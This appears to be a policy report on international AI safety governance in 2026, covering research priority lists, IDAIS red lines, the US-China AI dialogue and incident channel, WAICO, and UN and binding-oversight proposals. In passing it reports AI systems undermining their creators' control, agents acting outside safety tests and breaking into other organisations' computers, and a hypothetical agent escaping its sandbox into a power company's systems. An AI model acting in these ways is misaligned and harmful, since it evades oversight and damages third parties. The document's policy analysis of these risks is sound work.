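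The organisers also published a companion report on AI agents, with ten principles for managing their risks. One is *least privilege*, under which an agent that books travel, for example, would have no access to the payroll. Another is that people must be able to interrupt an agent. For each principle, the contributors described how governments including the US, China, Singapore and the EU approach it. Companies can apply such principles today, whereas the main list is mostly for researchers and their funders.

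Bengio, Kankanhalli and their co-authors also conceded that companies could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. They wanted stronger incentives and accountability as well as more research. This limits what even a perfect list of research priorities could achieve, and they still only hoped that their own list would influence research funding.

### The International AI Safety Report

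Governments have a formal role in the International AI Safety Report, the survey of evidence that the Bletchley participants asked for. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel, according to Bengio and colleagues. The countries include China, India, Kenya, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, so the group is much wider than the International Network.

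The United States backed the first edition but not the second. Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on earlier drafts but declined to support the final text. The Commerce Department, which the first edition had named, did not respond to a request for comment. The decision probably had little effect on the content, since American academics helped write it and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it. No Chinese company reviewed it, although Andrew Yao of Tsinghua was a senior adviser.

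The panel gave "technical feedback only", while Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the text and made no policy recommendations. They stated that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. China's nomination of a panel member is therefore not evidence that the Chinese government accepts the findings on, for example, loss of control.

The 2026 edition is narrower than the first. It omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, and leaves the broader concerns to bodies such as the UN's scientific panel. The British and American institutes had narrowed their work in a similar way a year earlier.

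The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to harm. The report doesn't recommend which risk to take, so Chinese and American officials could read the same chapter on cyberattacks and reasonably reach different decisions.

Bengio did not expect treaties to follow quickly. He said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that "international coordination can be informal" and that summits help it happen. He personally thought countries would eventually see an agreement as in their own interest, as they had with nuclear risks.

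### Red lines

Scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have gone further by recommending what governments should prohibit. Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023. A non-profit, the Safe AI Forum, now helps host the series.

At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed *red lines*, limits that no AI system should cross. They wanted to ban the development of systems that can copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The signatories included the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. The participants also presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to IDAIS's *Bringing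 together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

Six months later, in Venice, the scientists asked states to encourage AI safety institutes, according to the summary of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). They also wanted developers to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross the red lines. An institute would be an obvious body to check these demonstrations.

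In Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese and Western scientists called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They also warned that some existing AI systems had shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They came close to saying that developers had already crossed one of the red lines agreed in Beijing 16 months earlier. Developers faced no penalty because no government had adopted those lines.

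The fifth meeting, in London in 2026, focused on attacks by people using AI. The participants asked states to recognise the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. Governments may find this request easier to accept than a ban on whole types of system. The focus on misuse also fits Alvin Graylin's view that misuse is the more promising subject to raise with the Chinese side.

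In September 2026 three civil-society groups, also concerned about losing control of AI, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors (AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026)). The Beijing signatories had wanted to prohibit systems that could build such successors on their own.

### What institutes can do with these texts

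Song and colleagues distinguish *validation* (did the developers build the right system?) from *verification* (did they build the system right?). A medical chatbot that follows its instructions perfectly passes verification, but it fails validation if those instructions omit emergencies. Shared definitions like these help testers in different countries, such as Korea and China, tell each other what went wrong.

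The International AI Safety Report also gives countries without a laboratory the same summary of the evidence as countries with one. An official in Rwanda, for example, can cite it on biological risks without running any tests. But none of these texts is binding. The US withdrew its support from the report without breaking any obligation, and a company can ignore a red line even if its chief executive signed it.

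A more fundamental objection is that these texts obscure disagreement. In 2025 Song and colleagues reported that experts disagreed about loss of control, with some thinking it implausible in the next several years and others thinking it likely. The 2026 section on the same risk omits that passage, so a reader could easily think the dispute had ended. Red lines raise the same problem. Experts at a 2025 meeting in Athens discussed limits in areas such as large-scale manipulation and autonomous weapons but did not all agree on the specific lines, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026).

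Scientists who disagree about the risks of AI can still agree on which questions to study. If one puts the chance of losing control of AI within a few years at 1% and another at 50%, both should want tests that would show who is closer. This is a good argument for a shared list of research priorities, but a weaker one for red lines, because a government has to accept the answer before it bans anything.

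Governments may not share the scientists' priorities. Brookings reported that in consultations before a UN meeting on AI governance in summer 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua wants scientists in China, the US and elsewhere to work out together what evidence a developer should provide before deployment, and how outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets. Dong also thinks it naive to expect verification to remove politics completely, since people would still have to decide where to set the red lines.

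## The US-China dialogue and the channel for AI incidents

The scientists' agreements describe dangers but leave it to governments to act on them. In September 2026 the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. As of early December, neither government had explained how the channel would work.

### Talks before the September summit

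The unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua began in 2019 helped prepare the first government talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*.

A large American delegation arrived at the Geneva talks with high hopes, but the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic, according to four attendees cited in the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did agree that humans, not AI, must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chen recalled this precedent to Reuters in May 2026, when the two governments still had not resumed their talks on AI.

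They returned to the subject when President Trump visited Beijing that month. American media reported that the AI topics for the summit were unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by groups outside government, according to The Wire China. Beijing then confirmed that the two sides would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). Over the summer, AI agents from several American companies and at least one Chinese company acted outside their safety tests, and some broke into other organisations' computers (German Marshall Fund, *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, 2026).

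The first session took place in the US shortly before Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry announced the session but gave no agenda or list of participants, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on creating the incident channel during the pre-summit meetings, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

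### Two versions of one agreement

Each government published its own list of results. The US list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and its wording also appears in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's list is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

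| Point | American text | Chinese text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
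| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Choice of term | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The passages on the dialogue and the channel match so closely that negotiators probably settled them together. Neither side promised to limit a model, share a test result or answer a question.

The only real discrepancy between the two texts is the choice of term. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because "artificial means it's fake", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Researchers usually reserve the word for AI that far exceeds human ability, and in that sense there might never have been an "SI incident". The Trump administration uses it for AI in general, so the two texts probably describe the same channel. But the White House wrote that the term covers "the applicable emerging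 technologies" without listing them, so if a hospital's chatbot leaked patient records across the border, officials could argue about whether the technology was "applicable" before discussing the leak.

The Chinese record does not confirm that Xi accepted the term. Xinhua used only "AI" in September and again in its report on the leaders' next meeting.

### November: a speech and a summit

Bessent gave the fullest account of American expectations on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

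This went further than the September texts, which mention only an exchange of views, because officials can act on a testing practice. Bessent also described the channel more specifically, as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, around a summit of Pacific economies. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for US-China relations as a whole. Xinhua's account does not mention the AI dialogue, the incident channel, model testing or military AI.

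The US had not yet published its own account of the meeting when The Straits Times reported on it in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The American version came mainly from what Bessent and Trump told journalists the next day.

The dialogue appears to have met in November only if the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen counts, where Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump. In September, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had suggested that the "next exchange" meant the leaders' meeting. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of officials or experts, or to have named anyone who would attend one. The presidents also had to cover trade, Taiwan and drugs, so they are unlikely to have compared ways of testing models. They expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

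### Humans in military decisions

The most concrete result reported from Shenzhen concerns weapons. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, but he described the agreement in three ways, all quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

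These are different rules. If a general approves a bombing campaign and software then picks each target without further review, the campaign satisfies the last version because a human launched the operation. It breaks the version about "any" decision because the software chose the targets alone.

The governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out. A person can participate without having much control, for example if an officer has ten seconds to approve fifty targets.

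The 2024 nuclear statement was narrower and clearer than the Shenzhen understanding. It concerned the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, which is rare and easy to recognise, and both governments endorsed it. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more situations, but the evidence for it comes from American descriptions. Xi's call for human control is consistent with the understanding, though he could have made the same call without agreeing to anything military.

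### How an incident channel might work

Almost every step in using the channel remains unsettled.

| Step | What the governments have made public | What they still have to settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect the incident | Nothing | Whether companies must tell their own government, and how quickly |
| Decide that it counts | It involves AI (or "SI") and, according to Bessent, is serious | How much damage, or what behaviour, is serious enough |
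| Make the call | The channel is bilateral and direct | Which office calls, which one answers, and whether someone is always on duty |
| Share information | Nothing | What a notification contains and how the receiver may use it |
| Check the claim | Nothing | What evidence the other side may ask for |

In a hypothetical incident, a Chinese company is testing how well an agent can hack when the agent escapes its sandbox and gets into the billing computers of a power company in Ohio.

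If the Chinese developer notices the escape first, Beijing can warn Washington, provided the developer tells its government promptly. The developer may hesitate, because reporting the escape could bring punishment. If the power company notices the agent first, Washington can only ask whether it came from China, and Chinese officials may not know.

Chen reported that Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI suggested a "no-blame" hotline for suspected incidents. A government could call before it was sure of the facts, and the call would not be an admission of guilt, so the two governments would probably warn each other earlier. The no-blame rule would not protect a developer from its own regulator, so each country would need a similar rule at home.

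Another problem, which Berkowitz noted, is that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. If the governments wait for serious damage, the warning comes too late to prevent it. If they report every agent that leaves its sandbox, officials may stop paying attention. One workable rule would be to call whenever an agent has reached, or could soon reach, computers in the other country. The Ohio case would qualify even if the agent had only read a few electricity bills.

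The channel also needs someone to answer it. The trade officials who negotiated it already know each other, but a finance or commerce ministry seems poorly suited to handling a cyber emergency outside office hours. The two militaries have a hotline, and according to Xinhua they agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. However, Chen reported American complaints about China's handling of the hotline, and a call from the military could make an accident look like an attack. Technical staff who are always on duty and can quickly reach political leaders would suit the Ohio case better.

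The power company needs to know which internet addresses the agent is using, which passwords it has stolen and how to shut it out. Chinese officials could share all of that with little risk. They would be more reluctant to explain how the agent escaped or which unknown security hole it used, because American officials could repair the hole or exploit it against someone else. They might also want to hide how capable the model is.

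The hardest step is checking whether the escape was an accident. If Beijing reports that the agent was active from 14:00 to 17:00 and used three particular servers, the power company can compare this with its own records. But the records cannot show intent. An intelligence service could send an agent to steal files, then report an escape once somebody noticed. An accident is more believable if the warning arrives before the victim has found anything, the activity stops when promised, and the agent took nothing that a spy would want. If the model is open-weight, American testers could also run it in a similar sandbox to see whether it escapes again.

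Open-weight models also create the worst case for the channel. A criminal in another country could download a Chinese model and use it against the power company. American investigators might recognise the model and suspect Beijing. Chinese officials could truthfully deny involvement, but they would also deny it if they were guilty.

Berkowitz wrote that some people liken the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but the comparison is only partly useful. American and Soviet leaders could detect a missile launch with their own radar and satellites and then use the line to discuss it. Neither Washington nor Beijing has a comparable way to see what an AI agent is doing inside the other country's laboratories, so each depends more on the other's word.

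An agent may also cause damage in minutes, while a message between ministries could take hours. The channel is therefore better suited to keeping a government from mistaking an accident for an attack than to stopping the accident. That is still useful, and it fits Bessent's stated aim of preventing a misunderstanding.

### A possible role for CAISI and CnAISDA

Neither government has publicly given its AI safety institute, or the nearest equivalent, a role in the dialogue or the channel. However, CAISI works on the testing practices that Bessent wanted to exchange. CnAISDA could act as China's point of contact, but its members would have to supply the engineers.

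CAISI's work on adversaries' AI systems and BAAI's listing on the US Entity List would make cooperation awkward. The two countries also test models for different things before release, mainly political content in China and hacking ability in the US, so officials could agree that developers should run pre-release tests and still have quite different tests in mind.

American and Chinese officials could most safely start with methods that are already public, such as those in the International Network's guide, because the Americans would reveal nothing new by discussing them. Techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities in hacking tests are much more sensitive.

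In an incident, the institutes could help judge how serious it was and try to reproduce what the AI agent did. They would be less useful for answering urgent calls, which is work for agencies that already respond to cyberattacks.

### How far the dialogue should go

Commentators disagree about the dialogue's purpose. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants it to aim for safety agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this treats the talks like arms control negotiations. Paul Triolo doesn't expect arms control either, but thinks the two governments could set up a "crisis management mechanism" and define red lines.

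Triolo's version is closer to the September agreement, while McGuire's would require limits that Trump rejected as soon as Xi's visit ended. Trump told reporters that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", CBS News reported. He put the American lead at a year or more. The 2026 Singapore Consensus gave a shorter gap between the best closed models and open-weight ones, many of which are Chinese.

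In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day he was open to working with China on safeguards but insisted that "whoever wins SI wins", quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told Global Times that the US seemed to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

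These aims are partly compatible. A government can report an escaped AI agent without slowing its own companies. Comparing test methods is harder to reconcile with keeping a lead, because better tests show developers where their models are weak.

The September texts commit both countries to a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", but the governments did not agree on what fairness rules out. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said it includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Trump's stated goal of staying well ahead.

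### Chips, copying and control

The dispute over chips has continued during the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies can rent in data centres abroad. The rule took effect on the day the presidents met. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times reported that the agencies led by Bessent and Rubio had helped to draft the latest curbs.

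Bessent told CNBC that the American lead in AI was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. If he is right, chip controls and the dialogue serve the same purpose. Chinese officials have little reason to agree, because the controls also hold back companies that have nothing to do with cyberattacks.

The dispute is more dangerous for the AI dialogue because the two sides held their first session on AI within the trade negotiations. This gave the dialogue senior attention and a regular place to meet, but the trade truce, which the leaders extended in September by only two months, runs out in January. If the trade talks break down, the AI talks may stop too, just when a channel between the two governments would be most useful. A separate technical office could keep answering calls if that happened.

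American companies also accuse Chinese ones of copying their models by *distillation*, sending a model tens of thousands of questions and training a cheaper model to imitate the answers. The White House said in the spring that it had evidence of such campaigns and was considering measures against those responsible, according to MeriTalk. The accusation affects cooperation on testing because a tester also sends a model thousands of questions and keeps the answers, so an American company could reasonably worry that a Chinese evaluation would also be used to copy its model. Sharing only the questions, or running them on the developer's own computers, would reduce the risk.

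Chinese state media and commentators were also suspicious. When the plan for the September talks became public in July, they argued that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race (Asia Times, 2026). Beijing supports talks on AI but objects to treating the technology as a field of confrontation. In November, Wang called for more cooperation on AI and opposed overusing security and politics as reasons to restrict it, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026).

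Xi pairs his call for human control of AI with a call for the US to manage its rivalry with China. At the White House in September, he said that both countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI development under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). American officials can accept that statement and still reject the rest of China's position, because they see chip controls as a way to keep a dangerous technology in safe hands.

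Some analysts think Beijing gains from the talks even if they produce nothing. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, as saying that the summits had met Xi's goal "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". But Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing told CBS News that the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability last beyond the leaders' personal relationship. The details of the incident channel would help settle the argument, because a government that only wants to keep talking has no need to name a duty officer or agree on what a warning must contain.

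## Proposals for a wider or binding body

The US-China channel for AI incidents excludes other countries and does not limit what companies may release. In 2026, governments and the UN put forward several wider or stricter plans. China founded WAICO, an intergovernmental organisation that any state may join. In September, the UN Secretary-General proposed a framework for managing AI risks, Singapore proposed a UN convention on AI safety, and more than 20 governments called for binding oversight of the most advanced models. WAICO is the furthest along, but safety is only a small part of its work.

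### Who belongs to WAICO and how it decides

In Shanghai on 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced China's plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in the same city, where WAICO will have its headquarters (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). WAICO is not part of the UN system (Caixin Global, *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations*, 2026), although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

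More countries soon signed, including Vietnam, Brunei, Iran, Togo, Sudan, Georgia and Tanzania on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 members: 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38, the business newspaper Yicai reported.

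SESEC's list includes seven of ASEAN's eleven members, among them Malaysia, which will host the secretariat of ASEAN AI Safe. It does not include Singapore, India or any EU country. Kenya is the only member of the International Network that also joined WAICO.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, analyzed the WAICO agreement article by article. A Council of all members makes decisions at plenary sessions, and a Secretariat carries them out. Members first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. If all 38 signatories become full members, 26 would have to attend, and as few as 18 votes could decide a matter. Unlike in ASEAN, where one government can block a text, a WAICO member that objects can be outvoted.

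The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. Magliveras worried that WAICO might start with only three members, in which case two would be a quorum and one vote could carry a decision. The other member present would have to abstain, since one vote out of two falls short of two-thirds. Beijing Daily reported that China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, and the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported that the Russian government accepted it later that month. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reported that the agreement took effect on 26 November, but it gave the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. No third ratification appears to be public.

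The Council will set each member's yearly payment on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, which has ten classes of countries and another for the poorest. It may also accept money from companies and individuals if this does not distort WAICO's purposes. A company that sells AI models could therefore help pay for a body that aligns technical standards for those models. Magliveras expects the Council to fill in the details in its financial regulations.

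### Safety and development in WAICO

The agreement gives WAICO four purposes and limits it to civilian uses. One purpose is to address AI risks together and promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy. The other three are to make AI available to everyone, keep the conditions for its development open and fair, and close the gap between countries that have the technology and those that don't.

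Magliveras lists six functions, none of which is testing models. The closest to safety is aligning governance rules and technical standards. The three priorities that Xinhua reported after the signing also leave out safety: training and technical help, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support for the UN. Xinhua added that joining would not put unnecessary restrictions on any country's AI development.

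If a hospital in Zambia, a founding member of WAICO, wanted software that reads chest X-rays, WAICO could introduce it to a Chinese supplier and train its staff. But WAICO has no stated role in checking how often the software misses tuberculosis, so the hospital would have to trust the supplier or find someone else to test it.

Governments have sensible reasons to join anyway. Kazakhstan wanted to exchange good practice, build its abilities and narrow the technology gap, according to the Kazakh news site Zakon.kz. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Veronika Blablová thought that WAICO treats AI safety as a matter of spreading abilities to states that lack them. AI safety institutes use "safety" mainly to mean looking for dangerous abilities and faulty safeguards. The two aims can conflict, because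 a capable open-weight model that helps a country's engineers also helps its criminals.

Blablová mentioned studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. If WAICO encouraged stricter testing, its members would benefit directly, since many will probably use Chinese models. She saw little sign of new projects so far. WAICO seemed mostly to group together activities China already ran with individual countries, and President Xi promised training, seminars, regional centres and a weather-warning system.

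Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 was more worried. He argued in the same collection that institutions gain influence by training officials, setting standards and bringing governments together, until their approach becomes normal practice. He thinks China's approach gives states too much control over information and too little weight to human rights. His account of how influence spreads is plausible, since the British institute has gained influence abroad in a similar way, by giving away its testing software. But Caster also described China's leadership as more hope than reality for now, and SESEC reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership after the signing.

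WAICO does not appear to have taken over CnAISDA's role abroad, and neither body has announced a transfer. Singer and colleagues judged in 2025 that this role was to represent China. CnAISDA held its closed meeting in Shanghai two days after the signing. WAICO's members are governments, whereas CnAISDA's are Chinese institutions. Foreign institutes that want a partner for a test therefore still need one of CnAISDA's laboratories, although foreign ministers can now discuss AI with Beijing through WAICO.

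### The UN framework and Singapore's convention

Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023 and said every nation needs "a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN already offers such a seat. In August 2025, General Assembly resolution 79/325 set out how two new bodies would work: a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. Magliveras pointed out that neither can lead to binding rules.

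In September Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, intended to build global consensus on how to govern the technology. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited it as an example of a mechanism that could oversee the sharing of information about incidents, The Straits Times reported. With a standing arrangement for such sharing, Australia could have warned every health ministry with a similar portal within days of the OpenAI agent's intrusion in June.

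Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further that month by proposing a UN framework convention on AI safety in the General Assembly. He argued that countries need common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026).

A framework convention is a treaty that starts with general duties and leaves the strict ones for later. It usually works in three steps:

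1. Governments ratify a treaty in which they agree on an aim and promise to cooperate, exchange information and keep meeting.
2. At those meetings they review the evidence and negotiate *protocols*, further treaties with specific limits.
3. Each protocol binds only the countries that ratify it.

Governments protected the ozone layer by agreeing on a general convention first and binding limits later. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed them to research and the exchange of information but did not limit any chemical. The Montreal Protocol, added two years later, set dates for cutting the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The same approach worked less well for climate change. The climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding targets for rich countries, but the United States signed it and never ratified it.

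An AI convention might begin by requiring each country to report serious incidents and name a body that can assess AI systems. A later protocol could forbid the release of any model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Governments that disagree about the protocol could still join the convention. The danger is that they would treat its general promises as enough.

One framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. The EU, the UK, the US, Israel, Norway and six others signed that day, according to a Council of the EU document. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its parties can choose their own measures to put it into effect. OODA Loop's *US, Britain, EU to sign first international AI treaty* quotes Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert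 who took part in the drafting for civil-society groups, as telling Reuters that negotiators had "watered down" the text into broad principles. Georgia signed both this convention and the WAICO agreement, so joining one does not rule out joining the other.

### The call for binding oversight

The September declaration went further than the other proposals. Its signatories, more than 20 countries and the EU, called for binding international government oversight and control of frontier models to replace self-regulation by companies, according to The Straits Times. Chatham House counted 21 parties. Norway and Finland led the call, and Australia, Canada and Singapore joined it.

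The UK did not sign, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for one set of global principles and standards in the same month. The British government has not publicly explained the difference. It may not have wanted to demand binding rules for the world while its own system for testing models was voluntary. These two sources name neither the US nor China as a signatory.

Singapore signed even though it relies mostly on voluntary frameworks at home. A small country's laws have little effect on a developer in California or Hangzhou. Such a country gains more from international rules, because the developer's own government would have to enforce them.

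The declaration itself creates no legal duty, and most of the companies it is aimed at are in countries that have not joined. The signatories could still use access to their markets as leverage. The EU, for example, can keep a product off sale until the company meets its rules, and few large developers would want to lose European customers. This works for a chatbot that a company hosts but badly for an open-weight model, because a user in Oslo can download the file from a server anywhere.

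### Should the rules bind?

Supporters of binding rules argue that voluntary testing cannot stop a dangerous release. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic released a model even though the British and American institutes had got past the safeguards they tested. The institutes could not have blocked the release even if they had found something worse.

Competition strengthens the argument for an international rule. A company that holds a model back for two more months of safety work may lose customers to one that does not. A country that imposes the delay alone puts its own companies at the same disadvantage. A rule that applied everywhere would remove this disadvantage, because competitors would face the same delay.

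The US government disagrees. Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, said at the same Singapore conference as Gill in October that the response to new cyber threats could not be left to global institutions with "slow-moving, bureaucratized deliberation". He wanted "trusted and willing partners" to lead it without waiting for everyone to agree. Cairncross was talking about cybersecurity, but President Trump has opposed global rules on AI in general.

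The Council of Europe's convention supports Cairncross's argument that agreements among many countries take a long time. A committee began to study the idea in 2019, and the text opened for signature five years later. ChatGPT came out in between, and the technology changed a great deal while the drafters worked. Fanucci's complaint fits Cairncross's other point, that a text for many countries ends up weak. WAICO went from proposal to signature in under a year, but one government devised it, and it requires little of its members.

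Small groups can act faster than a body with 190 members and can share secrets that such a body could not. The UK and Canada, for example, plan to share them through Five Eyes intelligence channels. But even a trusted partner can lack guarantees, as the UK did in the September dispute over its access to American models, when it had no agreement to invoke. A small group also offers no help to a country outside it whose hospital or power grid is attacked by an AI agent from a member country.

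The worry about innovation is partly that a rule that fits today's models may make no sense for next year's. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic made a similar point about legal liability at the Singapore conference. He thought it very hard to decide in advance who should pay when someone exploits an AI system, because people can use models for almost anything. A framework convention partly answers this objection, because governments can put the technical limits in protocols and revise them. But it does not help a company that has to wait for a test while a competitor in a country outside the treaty sells its product.

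A duty to report serious incidents would probably be the easiest binding rule to agree on. It would not delay model releases, and the US and China have already accepted the idea of warning each other about such incidents. It would also produce evidence that governments need before they can agree on limits. Limits on releases would be harder to agree on, because they would do little without the US and China, and the US currently rejects them.

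### What the proposals would ask of national institutes

| Proposal | Legal force | Role for national institutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WAICO | Treaty, but without known limits on AI models | None named; the Council could involve them through working groups |
| Guterres's framework | Aims at consensus | Possible sources of incident reports |
| Singapore's convention | Binding on countries that ratify it | Possible testers under common standards |
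| September declaration | Non-binding call for binding rules | Depends on the oversight that governments set up |

Gill gives the clearest account of what institutes could do in a global system. He wants minimum standards for AI tests, like those for accounting, and certified independent auditors who can judge whether a system behaves acceptably. In accounting, one body writes the standards, an auditor checks the company's books against them, and a regulator can act on what the auditor finds. An AI safety institute could help write the tests and certify the auditors. A country without a laboratory could then accept a certified auditor's report on a chatbot.

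Businesses might also support this. Gracie Lin, who runs the crypto exchange OKX in Singapore and Australia, told the conference that companies should not have to repeat tests that developers and outside evaluators had already run. She wanted enough access to test models for her company's own uses. The proposal shares a weakness with accounting, where the company pays its auditor. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts for years before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

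Binding rules would also make more depend on the institutes' measurements. Suppose a protocol bars any model that solves more than 50% of a set of 200 hacking tasks, and a new model solves 48%. The 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the model's true success rate could easily be above the limit. A second institute with slightly different settings might report 53%. Today the two institutes would compare their code to learn why their results differ, but under the protocol the developer's lawyers would also challenge the 53% result, because it would keep the model off the market.

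Araujo and colleagues saw an advantage in the institutes' lack of power because it keeps them out of political fights. A treaty could preserve this advantage by separating testing from decision-making. The Montreal Protocol makes a similar separation for ozone. Expert panels assess the evidence at least every four years, and governments decide whether to tighten the limits.
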